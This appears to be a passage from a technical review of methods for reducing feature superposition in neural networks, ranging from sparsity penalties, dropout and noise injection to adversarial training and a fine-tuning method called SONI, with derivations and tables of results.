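The isolated features add nothing to the sum, so this is the bound for the whole layer. Compared with the minimum without isolation, it is higher by the fraction

k(n − m) / (n(m − k))

With five features in two dimensions, isolating one raises the minimum from 7.5 to 12. The other four features have to share a single line, so each of their 12 ordered pairs contributes a squared overlap of 1. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, isolating one raises the minimum by only about 3%:

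| Features isolated (n = 400, m = 30) | Minimum total squared overlap | Increase | Average for each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,933 | – | 12.3 |
| 1 | 5,091 | 3% | 12.8 |
| 3 | 5,440 | 10% | 13.7 |
| 15 | 9,497 | 93% | 24.7 |
| 29 | 137,270 | 2,683% | 370 |

Isolating a few features in a wide layer adds little overlap among the others, because they lose only a small part of their space and many features share the extra overlap. If k features are isolated in a layer with m dimensions, the increase is always less than k/(m − k), however many features there are in total. In a layer with 768 dimensions, it is at most 0.13% for one isolated feature and about 11% for 77. The overlap rises steeply only when k approaches m and the other features have almost no space left.

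This bound counts even harmless negative overlaps in full, so it helps to measure the effect of isolating a feature in errors too. Suppose 60 rare features form 30 antipodal pairs in 30 dimensions, and we isolate one of them. Its former partner can join two other pairs to form a pentagon, which leaves 27 pairs, one pentagon and one isolated feature, still in 30 dimensions. By the earlier calculation, the pentagon avoids 4.52 of the five errors that dropping its features would cause. Isolating one feature therefore adds about 0.48 errors, roughly half as many as dropping one.

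In the five-feature model, isolating one feature increases the error about three times as much. The pentagon avoids as much error as dropping 4.52 features would cause. After one feature is isolated, the remaining dimension has room for only one antipodal pair, so the model stores three features. Isolation therefore adds about as much error as dropping one and a half of the five features.

### Sparsity penalties

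Elhage and colleagues suggest removing superposition from their toy models by adding an L1 penalty, λ||h||₁, to the loss. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations, multiplied by a constant λ. They say this works but raises the loss, though they give no figures. They interpret the penalty as removing features below some threshold of importance, especially features that aren't aligned with neurons.

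We can derive this threshold by ignoring biases. Storing a feature at unit length along a neuron's axis then reduces the expected error by I_i p/3 and adds a penalty of λp/2, so it is worthwhile only if the importance I_i is above 1.5λ, or about 1.4λ if the model shortens the direction to reduce the penalty. The activation probability p cancels out, so the threshold is the same for rare and common features. The penalty favours features aligned with single neurons, because a unit-length direction spread evenly over r neurons has an L1 norm of √r instead of 1, which makes its threshold √r times higher.

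The method doesn't penalise overlap itself. If two features form an antipodal pair on a neuron's axis, each incurs the same penalty when active alone as it would if it had its own neuron. When both are active, they partly cancel, so the penalty is lower than it would be with separate neurons. For rare features of equal importance, a penalty strong enough to break up these pairs would also be roughly strong enough to remove every feature. The method can remove overlap when features differ in importance, because λ can then be set so that only m features are above the threshold.

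Elhage and colleagues also argue that a weak penalty should reduce superposition slightly while barely raising the loss, because the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum. This makes sense for small changes in angles and lengths, but replacing an antipodal pair with a single feature is a large change and can raise the loss considerably.

### Shared neurons in a layer with room

A sparsity penalty can even cause overlap in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature. As mentioned earlier, features that by chance start closest to the same neuron can stay there. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) calls this incidental polysemanticity.

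Early in training, each weight of a feature grows in proportion to its current size, while an L1 penalty shrinks every weight at the same constant rate. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one where its weight was largest at the start. If two features end up on the same neuron with weights of the same sign, they interfere positively, and training pushes one of them off that neuron. If their weights have opposite signs, they form an antipodal pair.

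With n features and m neurons, the probability that two given features start with their largest weights on the same neuron is 1/m. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and the signs are opposite in half of the collisions, so we should expect about n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Small trained models of these sizes closely matched the estimate.

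In those models, only one feature was active at a time, so the sharing caused no errors. If features were sometimes active together, the sharing would cause errors, but the penalty could still keep the pairs in place. If one feature in a pair turns by a small angle θ from the shared axis towards an unused neuron, the overlap shrinks only in proportion to θ², while the L1 norm of the feature's direction grows in proportion to θ. For small enough angles, the increase in the penalty therefore outweighs the benefit, so gradient descent with small steps can't separate the features, even though a better solution exists.

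The penalty aligns features with particular neurons, which nothing else in the toy model does, but it may leave some features stuck sharing a neuron.

### Dropout

Dropout is a common training technique that sets each activation in a layer to zero with some probability. The forum post *Superposition and Dropout* applies it to the hidden layer of the toy model. With five features in two dimensions, the model formed antipodal pairs along the neurons' axes and never reached the usual pentagon. Dropout therefore aligned features with neurons but did not make them all orthogonal, because the two features in each pair point in opposite directions.

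Dropout also reduced overlap in a larger model, with 20 features in five dimensions, when features were rare. But it made reconstruction worse, and longer training didn't fix this. A lower dropout rate of 0.15 gave intermediate results for both overlap and accuracy. A model trained without dropout, and stopped when it reached the same performance as the dropout model, still had much more superposition, which suggests that dropout wasn't just slowing training down.

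Dropout didn't help when features were common and differed in importance. In this case, an ordinary model stores only the most important features, but the model with dropout also stored less important ones weakly, which increased overlap. When all features were equally important, dropout only reduced overlap.

The post offers mostly speculative explanations. It suggests that dropout makes even the most important features unreliable, so the model shifts part of their representation to the biases, which dropout doesn't affect. Shorter directions also interfere less, so the model can add other features more easily.

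The post suggests that spreading a rare feature over many neurons makes it more likely that dropout will hit at least one of them. This can't fully explain the alignment, because losing part of a feature does less damage than losing all of it. Suppose there are two antipodal pairs in two dimensions, with no biases, one feature fully active, and each neuron dropped with probability q. If the pairs lie on the neurons' axes, dropout erases the feature with probability q, so the expected squared error is q. If we rotate the pairs by 45 degrees, errors become more frequent but smaller, and the expected squared error is still q.

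### Isotropic noise

Another approach is to add random noise that is equally strong in every direction. Its effect on the toy model depends on where we add it. If noise ε with variance σ² per dimension enters the hidden layer, the reading of feature i before the ReLU changes by W_i · ε. The variance of this change is

σ² ||W_i||²

which depends on the length of the feature's direction but not on its angle to the others. Such noise penalises storing a feature at all, much like weight decay, so it gives the model no direct reason to make features orthogonal.

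If the noise enters the input x instead, every feature receives a small random value, which leaks into the readings of the features it overlaps. The variance in reading i is then

σ² Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. For directions of length 1, this equals σ²/D_i, where D_i is the feature's dimensionality. It is σ² for a feature with its own dimension, 2σ² in an antipodal pair and 2.5σ² in a pentagon. Negative overlaps are no longer free, because the noise can be negative and then causes a positive false reading. Input noise therefore does penalise overlap, but if the model keeps all n features, the total can't fall below the bound.

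In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) studied input noise in larger networks. They trained an autoencoder with 10,000 ReLU neurons to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, using either raw pixels or 256-dimensional embeddings of small photographs. They found that more noise led to fewer active neurons per image, and that the neurons' biases became negative.

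The ReLU explains why. When a neuron is far below its threshold, its output stays at zero despite the noise. Near the threshold, the ReLU cuts off the negative half of the fluctuations, so noise raises the average output. Well above the threshold, all the noise gets through. A neuron therefore does best if it is usually far below the threshold and rises far above it when needed. To do this, it has to respond strongly to one distinctive pattern and ignore most of the input. Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

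Bricken and colleagues also derive a term for pairs of neurons. If two neurons have similar incoming weights, the same noise affects both, and their errors can add up. Training therefore favours neurons that have different incoming weights and are rarely active together. In networks trained on pixels, many neurons came to detect edges or small spots, as cells in the visual system do.

The effect on performance depended on the network. When Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise after training, the single-layer networks stayed sparse without performing worse. In image classification, moderate noise raised validation accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%, while the share of active neurons fell from 66% to as little as 45%. In a small language model with three blocks, adding noise before each block's feed-forward layer reduced the share of active neurons from 17%, 18% and 30% to 6%, 2% and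 13%. Only the strongest noise they tried noticeably harmed the model's performance. But in AlexNet, an older convolutional image classifier, validation accuracy fell from 82% to about 62%, and the apparent sparsity came from neurons that had stopped responding to any input.

When noise was added only deeper inside a three-layer network, training increased the weights in the layers before the noise, which made the activations so large that the noise hardly mattered. This is harder in the toy model because it uses the same weights to store and read features, so larger weights would make the readings too high.

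These experiments measure how many neurons are active, not the angles between features. A neuron that rarely fires can still respond to two unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues suggest only that noisy training could remove polysemanticity. Lecomte et al. give a reason for caution by showing that noise can also lock features into sharing a neuron.

### Wider layers

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) gave the network more neurons than features. They generated 512 sparse features, with eight active at a time on average, and compressed them into 64 dimensions with a fixed random matrix. The network had to recover the original features from this 64-dimensional input using a layer of up to 1,024 or more ReLU neurons.

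To measure alignment, they activated one feature at a time and recorded how each neuron responded. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if more than 99.9% of its total response came from one feature.

Models with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates, but they had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. The other four had neurons that were almost monosemantic. In this setting, aligning features with neurons didn't increase the loss, and the degree of alignment depended on which of several equally good solutions training found.

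The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training by starting all biases near −1, which initially switched off every neuron and stopped learning. A small weight decay on the biases then slowly moved them towards zero until neurons began to respond. They turned the decay off for the second half of training so that it wouldn't affect the final solution.

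This produced highly monosemantic models even at low learning rates. It matched the best results from an L1 penalty on activations, in both loss and monosemanticity. But it didn't remove every polysemantic neuron. With 64 input dimensions, 65 neurons with positive biases still responded to many features, and together they made a broad adjustment to the output. The method was also less reliable on a harder task, computing absolute values, where it also needed slower weight decay or a higher learning rate.

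The effect on accuracy depended on width:

| Neurons (512 features) | Effect of the negative starting bias on the loss |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly worse |
| More than 512 | Slightly better |

Alignment in this experiment therefore mainly requires extra neurons and the computation to run them. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random before training, but removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that dense layers performed better with the same computation. Alignment also depended on sparsity. It began to decline at about 16 active features per input, and almost no monosemantic neurons were left at about 128, twice the number of input dimensions.

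The overlap in the input remains, since 512 directions still share 64 dimensions. The wide layer separates the features after they have been compressed. If no two features shared a neuron, they would be orthogonal in that layer, but the remaining polysemantic neurons add some overlap.

### Non-negative representations

In one special case, orthogonality does imply alignment with neurons. If a layer's activations can never be negative and each feature can be active alone, no feature's direction can have a negative entry. Two such directions are orthogonal only if they have no neurons in common, so m orthogonal features in a layer of m neurons must have one neuron each. Any overlap between such directions is positive, so antipodal pairs are impossible.

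*Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested a method of this kind on image classifiers. The researchers trained a network to give similar representations to different versions of the same image, with a ReLU to keep the representations non-negative, and then trained a linear classifier on them. On clean labels, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 52.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 66.8% to 66.7% on ImageNet-100.

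When Zhang and colleagues replaced 90% of the training labels with random ones, the non-negative representations were better by 9.2 and 13.7 percentage points. They use this result to dispute the common view that monosemantic features always reduce accuracy. They suggest that such features are better separated, so a classifier is less likely to fit the noise.

The comparison concerns a few standard image tasks, where a representation may not need to keep many rare features, so it doesn't contradict the calculation for the toy model, which has to reconstruct every feature. Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether each dimension responds to one concept, but this doesn't show that the underlying feature directions are orthogonal.

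### Mixtures of experts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes superposition as a consequence of architectures that allow it, not an inevitable property of neural networks. On this view, designers could restrict superposition from the start.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues pointed to the mixture of experts as a possible design for reducing overlap. Superposition saves neurons, but the main constraint on a large network is computation. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each input to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, and the others don't run. Neurons for German text then add no computation on French text. Such a network can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation, which reduces the pressure for features to share neurons.

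*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this idea with toy models in which each expert has its own small hidden space. It compared an ordinary model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, to models that divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary model used superposition heavily. The mixtures stored fewer features per dimension as the number of experts grew, and tended towards one.

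The mixtures had a higher loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. However, the models had the same total number of parameters, and the mixtures used only some of theirs on each input, whereas the argument from 2022 concerns equal computation. In separate experiments with equal numbers of active parameters, Chaudhari and colleagues again found less overlap in the mixtures. The sharp boundaries between dropping, sharing and isolating a feature also became gradual.

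Features in different experts can't interfere, because they don't share a hidden space. But if only one expert runs on each input, the output contains only the features that expert stores, so when two active features belong to different experts, the model misses one of them. Features within an expert can still overlap, as they did in a smaller model with three experts of two dimensions each. Chaudhari and colleagues measured this overlap but didn't try to align features with neurons.

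### Sparse weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the connections between neurons in language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The set of remaining connections could change during training, unlike the random connections that Jermyn and colleagues tried.

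A neuron with so few connections can read from or write to only a few channels, the individual dimensions of the activations that layers pass to each other. This discourages the model from spreading a concept over many channels. Gao and colleagues also required three quarters of the activations to be zero wherever layers read or write.

To test the result, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing everything else in the model with average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double.

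Making a model sparser without changing its size reduced its capability. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

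Some neurons and channels in the circuits had a single meaning across all the training data, but others did not. Small circuits don't guarantee that neurons are monosemantic. A 2026 paper reports a similar result for another method in its title, *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is evidence that the sparse models' computation is easier to follow, but neither study directly measures the angles between feature directions.

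Overlap is harder to measure in a language model than in a toy model because nobody knows the full list of features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes measuring it indirectly, by comparing a layer's actual width with the number of neurons the layer would need to represent the same features without interference. The paper estimates that number with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions, so the result depends on how well the autoencoder finds the features.

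## Does training against adversarial attacks reduce overlap?

An adversarial attack is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network err. The standard defence, adversarial training, generates attacks during training and teaches the network to give the right answer despite them. Overlap between features makes a network easier to attack, so this defence might also reduce overlap. It does in toy models, but mainly because the trained networks store fewer features.

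### How small changes add up

Suppose an attacker adds δ_j to each feature x_j of the toy model's input. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading of feature i changes by

Σ_j (W_i · W_j) δ_j

Row i of the Gram matrix contains the numbers that multiply the changes. Without overlap, the row for feature 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only a change to feature 1 affects its reading. With overlap, the row might be (1, 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, …), so changes to the other features also affect that reading.

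If 100 directions of length 1 spread out evenly in 20 dimensions, their overlaps are typically about 0.2. Suppose the attack can have a total size of 0.18, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is about 10% of the size of a typical input when p = 0.1. The attack that raises feature 1's reading the most makes each change proportional to the matching entry in the row. It raises feature 1 by 0.08 and moves each of the other 99 features by 0.016, up or down depending on the sign of the overlap. The change to feature 1 adds 0.08 to the reading and the 99 smaller changes together add 0.32, for a total of 0.40. Without overlap, the attacker could raise the reading by only 0.18.

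An attack of size ε can change the reading of a feature whose direction has length 1 by up to ε/√D_i, where D_i is the feature's dimensionality. The effect of random input noise also grows with 1/√D_i, but the contributions from different features mostly cancel. With 100 features, noise of the same total size typically changes the reading by a tenth as much as the attack.

Like input noise, an attack can make negative overlaps harmful, because pushing an absent feature slightly below zero raises the reading of any feature that overlaps negatively with it.

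### Vulnerability rises with superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested this in 2022 with attacks that were 10% of the average length (norm) of an input vector. They first searched for attacks by gradient descent, but this worked badly on very sparse inputs because most readings were below the ReLU's threshold, where a small change doesn't affect the loss. They instead calculated the best attack on each feature from its row of the Gram matrix and used the one that harmed the model most. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension.

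The models in this comparison also differed in the sparsity of their data, which could itself affect vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues varied the amount of compression more directly, in small linear classifiers. With as many dimensions as classes, the class directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the correct answer. When they fixed the number of dimensions and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. The attacks they found by search pointed in nearly the same direction as those they calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

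Shared geometry can also explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. In the experiment with correlated classes described earlier, only 5% of attacks transferred between training runs when the inputs were independent, but 98% did when correlations led every run to nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten dimensions.

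But networks can be vulnerable for other reasons. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, proved that ordinary training can produce a vulnerable network even when the features in the data are orthogonal. Gradient descent makes each neuron slightly sensitive to a mixture of many features. This has little effect on normal inputs, where few features are active, but an attack can change all the features in the mixture at once.

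### Removing superposition with large attacks

Elhage and colleagues also tried adversarial training, using the best attack on a randomly chosen feature. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks at 80% of the input norm, which they considered unreasonably large. They thought stronger kinds of attack might work better but did not try them, partly because of the resources required.

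A rough calculation that ignores biases suggests why the attacks had to be so large. Suppose every training input comes with an attack of size ε on one of the n features. If two features form an antipodal pair, an attack on either one raises its reading by √2 ε, which gives a squared error of 2ε². Attacks target one of the two on 2/n of the inputs, adding 4ε²/n to the expected loss. If the model stores only one of the features, attacks on it add ε²/n, but dropping the other feature adds p/3.

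Breaking up the pair therefore lowers the loss only if 3ε²/n is greater than p/3. Since the average squared norm of an input is np/3, this requires attacks larger than about 58% of the input norm. Above 100%, dropping the remaining feature too would lower the loss further. The 80% that Elhage and colleagues needed lies between these limits, although the exact values depend on the share of training inputs that are attacked.

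### Smaller attacks

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) studied adversarial training in more detail. Gorton and Lewis used a toy model with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden dimensions. They trained 30 models with activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.1, then adversarially trained new models over the same range.

Gorton and Lewis trained the new models for 150,000 steps, with half of the loss coming from clean inputs and half from attacked ones. To create each attack, they added a little noise to the input, which avoids the problem with the ReLU, and then took a single step in the direction that increased the loss fastest. Each attack's norm was 10% of the input's.

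At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models were less vulnerable to attack and had fewer features per dimension. In a pair of models that Gorton and Lewis examined closely, the average off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix was about half as large after adversarial training. They also drew each model as a network, with thicker lines between features that overlap more. The drawings looked very similar for ordinary and adversarially trained models, although the adversarially trained models had less superposition.

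The halved average doesn't show that each stored feature overlaps less with the others. Suppose a model stores 20 antipodal pairs in 20 dimensions, then drops one feature from each of ten pairs. The average overlap halves, but the ten remaining pairs overlap as much as before. Shorter directions would also reduce both the average and the number of features per dimension, which Gorton and Lewis calculated from the squared lengths.

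The size of the attacks may explain why the geometry changed so little. With 100 features, an attack of 10% of the input norm has a squared size of about p/3, the same as the loss from dropping one feature. If the features form 20 antipodal pairs, such an attack can cause a squared error of about 2p/3. Making all the stored features orthogonal would halve this error, but the model would have to drop 20 features, adding 20p/3 to the loss.

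The attack can cause more error when more features share the same dimensions. If all 100 features share the 20 dimensions evenly, the squared error can reach 25p/3 before the ReLU removes part of it. This is a reason to drop some features, but making the rest fully orthogonal would mean dropping 80.

Vulnerability generally rose with superposition in the ordinary models, but it dipped where the features formed antipodal pairs. The row formula doesn't predict this dip, since a single overlap of −1 gives an attacker as much leverage as 25 overlaps of 0.2. The adversarially trained models were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are easier to attack than others. More negative biases could also make a model more robust, because they suppress small false readings without changing any angles.

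### Which features disappear?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy model to study individual features, counting a feature as dropped if its direction vector was shorter than 0.01. With equal features, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary models at all four sparsity levels tested, from 0.78 to 0.90.

Elimadi chose this range because the difference appeared consistently there. At sparsities of 0.98 or more, which most favour superposition, both kinds of model kept every feature, so adversarial training didn't reduce the number of features stored.

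Elimadi's explanation is that adversarial training makes a model drop non-robust features, which are useful on clean inputs but easy for an attack to disrupt. To test this, Elimadi built a dataset with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level. The ordinary model dropped none at sparsities of 0.88 and 0.90, so the attacks must have caused the difference at those levels.

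However, the chosen amplitudes make this outcome almost inevitable. Missing a strong feature causes about 900 times as much squared error as missing a weak one. In Elimadi's data, active features also take values only between S and 1 before the scaling, so with S = 0.9 an active weak feature is always between 0.18 and 0.2. The published settings imply the following approximate values at that sparsity:

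| Quantity (S = 0.9) | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Largest value of a weak feature | 0.2 |
| Size of an attack | 0.9 |
| Added squared error from dropping all 70 weak features | 0.25 |
| Added squared error from dropping one strong feature | 3.3 |

An attack of this size could change about 20 weak features by their maximum value at once, although only seven are active on an average input. All 70 weak features together matter less than a tenth as much as one strong feature, so keeping them has little benefit in a model that has to withstand such attacks.

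The experiment therefore shows that adversarial training drops features that are much smaller than the attacks. It doesn't show how training affects features closer in size to the attacks, but gradually varying the amplitude could test this. Elimadi notes that the results can be sensitive to the ratio of the amplitudes.

The experiment with equal features also raises a problem for the explanation. Those features all had the same distribution, so none was inherently less robust, but adversarial training still made the model drop more of them. Overlap generally makes a model more vulnerable to attack, which could explain this result without dividing features into robust and non-robust ones.

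Elimadi also argues that the dropped features had more harmful overlaps. For each feature, Elimadi rescaled the directions to length 1 and added up the feature's overlaps with the others, keeping their signs. Kept features had totals near −1, which Elimadi takes as a sign of antipodal pairs. But an equilateral triangle also gives −1, as does a regular pentagon, where positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. The totals for dropped features are even harder to interpret, because rescaling gives length 1 to directions that were close to zero and barely affected the model's output.

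### Evidence from larger networks

In larger networks, the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust versions' activations more accurately.

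Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because more overlap between features makes an autoencoder's task harder. They also found that attacked images activated more autoencoder features than clean images did. In the last layer they tested, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under a strong multi-step attack.

They could think of no other change that would make reconstruction easier, but a later experiment suggests one. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small with and without attacks on its word representations. Adversarial training reduced the autoencoder's reconstruction error by 2.65%. On a task of choosing between two names, it reduced the number of active autoencoder features from 1,612 to 1,196.

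The variance of the model's activations also became more concentrated in a few directions. Elimadi treats this as separate evidence of a simpler representation. But this concentration could make the activations easier to reconstruct even if the angles between features stayed the same.

In other experiments, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimated this number with the autoencoder-based method described in the previous section. In small image classifiers, adversarial training cut the estimate by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes but raised it by up to 100% on tasks with two. Wider networks were also more likely to gain features.

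In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, the estimate fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The increase in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. The paper suggests that networks with spare capacity add features that help them resist attacks, while networks without it have to represent fewer features. The toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, is clearly short of capacity.

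### Fewer features or orthogonal ones?

In the toy models, adversarial training mainly reduces the number of features represented, and the remaining features still overlap. Elimadi's model kept 30 of its 100 features in 20 dimensions, so it would have to drop at least ten more for the rest to be orthogonal. If each feature's direction has length 1, the total squared overlap among the 30 is at least 15, or 0.5 per feature, compared with at least 400, or 4 per feature, for all 100. The remaining features can therefore overlap much less than before, but only because the model dropped the others.

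Adversarial training can sometimes remove interference without dropping features. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, it removes the faint mixtures from each neuron's weights and leaves most of what the neuron learned in place. In their experiments on image classifiers, most neurons' weights before and after adversarial training had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more. This works in their theory because the mixtures aren't needed for accuracy. Overlap in the toy model, by contrast, lets the model store features that otherwise wouldn't fit.

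Adversarial training also gives researchers no direct way to choose which feature becomes orthogonal. Stevinson and colleagues made that choice with an explicit constraint that kept one class direction orthogonal to all the others throughout training. The other classes still overlapped, and attacks between them left the isolated class's inputs unchanged.

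## Can fine-tuning with targeted noise isolate one chosen feature?

One way to remove a concept from a network is to erase its direction. If v is that direction, scaled to length 1, this means replacing each hidden vector h with h − (h · v)v, which subtracts the part of h that lies along v. Erasing a direction also damages every feature that overlaps with the target. In a regular pentagon, the two features next to the target would keep about 90% of their own readings, but the two on the far side would keep only about 35%. If the target were at right angles to all the other features, erasing it would leave their readings unchanged.

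SONI (Selective Orthogonalisation via Noise Injection) is a fine-tuning method that aims to put one chosen feature in this position and leave the rest of the layer in superposition. Its developers described it in a 2026 forum post, which grew out of their final project for TARA, a 14-week part-time AI safety training programme in the Asia-Pacific region. They add random noise along the target feature's direction during fine-tuning. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors this noise causes, which it can do by turning the other features away from the target.

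### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. Train the toy model in the usual way until its loss levels off.
2. Pick a target feature that overlaps strongly with others, and record its direction v.
3. Fine-tune the model with the same loss function, adding noise along v to the hidden vectors.
4. Check the target's overlaps, length and direction, as well as the model's error.

In step 2, the developers read v directly from W. They also estimated it from activations by subtracting the average hidden vector when the target is inactive from the average when it is active. This worked equally well, as expected when features are independent, because the other features contribute the same amount to both averages and cancel out. The difference is half of W_t, the target's column of W, because an active feature has an average value of 1/2.

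Noise of constant strength along v would defeat the purpose. It would disturb the target's own reading most and leave orthogonal features alone, so training would have a reason to shorten the target or move it off v. SONI therefore adjusts the noise according to the cosine between the hidden vector and the target:

c = (h · v) / ||h||

The noisy hidden vector is

h̃ = h + σ f(c) z v

where σ sets the overall strength of the noise, z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and f is a function with values between 0 and 1:

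| Cosine c | Where h points | f(c) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Opposite the target | 1 |
| 0 | At right angles to the target | 0 |
| Just below 1 | Almost along the target | 1 |
| 1 | Exactly along the target | 0 |

Straight lines connect these points, so f(c) is close to |c| over most of the range. When only one feature is active, h lies along that feature's direction, and c is the cosine of the angle between that feature and the target. The noise is therefore zero when the active feature is the target itself or is at right angles to it, and largest when the active feature is the target's antipodal partner.

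The developers also allowed f to stay at zero over small ranges around c = 0 and just below c = 1, to stop directions from oscillating. In their tests, the range around c = 0 had almost no effect on the target's length and left larger overlaps, so they removed it.

SONI grew out of experiments with noise in every direction, in which the strength of the noise controlled how much superposition the model used. Its developers tried additive, multiplicative and rotational noise. Additive noise worked about as well as rotational noise and needed far less computation. As the earlier calculation for isotropic noise shows, such noise in the hidden layer penalises a feature's length regardless of its angle, so it can reduce superposition by making the model drop features.

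To judge the result, the developers track the largest absolute cosine between the target and any other feature the model still stores, and the sum of the squared cosines. They also track the target's length, its drift from the original direction v, and the training and test errors.

### The penalty hidden in the noise

Before the ReLU, the noise changes the reading of feature i by σ f(c) z (W_i · v). If the reading stays above zero, the ReLU passes the whole change on to the output. The change averages to zero because z does, but its square does not, so the expected squared error of that reading rises by

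σ² f(c)² (W_i · v)²

The loss multiplies this by the feature's importance. A reading far below zero adds nothing, because the ReLU still outputs zero. A reading exactly at zero adds half the full amount, because only upward changes affect the output.

So although SONI doesn't change the loss function, its noise acts like an extra term in the loss. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* also treats noise as regularisation, studying Gaussian noise in networks with several layers. SONI's term is unusual in that the factor f(c)² depends on the direction of the current input's hidden vector, while (W_i · v)² depends on how much a reading relies on the target's direction, v. Noise raises the loss only if the hidden vector is at an oblique angle to v and some active reading relies on v.

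Suppose feature j is active alone and its direction has length 1. With f(c) = |c|, the noise adds a penalty of σ²c⁴ for feature j's own reading. Feature j can also cause a false reading of the target. If that reading is above zero, the noise adds a further penalty of σ²||W_t||²c², which is σ²c² if the target's direction also has length 1.

Both penalties shrink quickly as the overlap decreases. At a cosine of 0.1, they are 0.0001σ² and 0.01σ², compared with σ² for an antipodal partner's own reading. A negative bias can remove most of the second penalty by keeping the target's false reading below zero. SONI therefore strongly discourages large overlaps but has little effect on small ones. This fits the developers' report that the method greatly increases orthogonality but doesn't force it to be perfect.

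### Does the noise only rotate features?

The developers argue that the noise exerts a "purely rotational force", meaning that it turns feature directions without changing their length. Their proof starts from the cosine. Making h longer or shorter doesn't change c, so the slope of c with respect to h should have no component along h. Written out, the slope is

∇c = (v − c h/||h||) / ||h||

The dot product of ∇c with h is (h · v)/||h|| − c, which is zero by the definition of c. The gradient of f(c) is f′(c)∇c, so it is also perpendicular to h.

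But it covers only one of the routes by which noise affects training. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the noisy vector h̃. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to h is

g + σ z f'(c) (g · v) ∇c

Only the second term has to be perpendicular to h. The first term can point in any direction, and it includes the effect of the errors the noise has just caused.

The toy model also uses W twice, to store features and to read them out. The proof doesn't cover the readout. For a fixed hidden vector, the slope of the expected penalty with respect to W_i is

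2σ² f(c)² (W_i · v) v

This points along v, so gradient descent removes the part of W_i that lies along the target and leaves the rest. That usually shortens W_i as well as turning it. For example, a far corner of the pentagon is at 144 degrees to the target, with coordinates of about −0.81 along v and 0.59 perpendicular to it. Removing the first coordinate makes the feature orthogonal to the target but also cuts its length from 1 to about 0.59. The ordinary loss can then lengthen it again if there is room.

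We can compare the two effects by treating the penalty on a feature's own reading as a function of its length and its angle θ to the target. With f(c) = |c|, the force that shortens the feature is |cot θ|/2 times the force that turns it:

| Angle to the target | Cosine | Penalty on own reading, in units of σ² | Shortening force relative to turning force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84° | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
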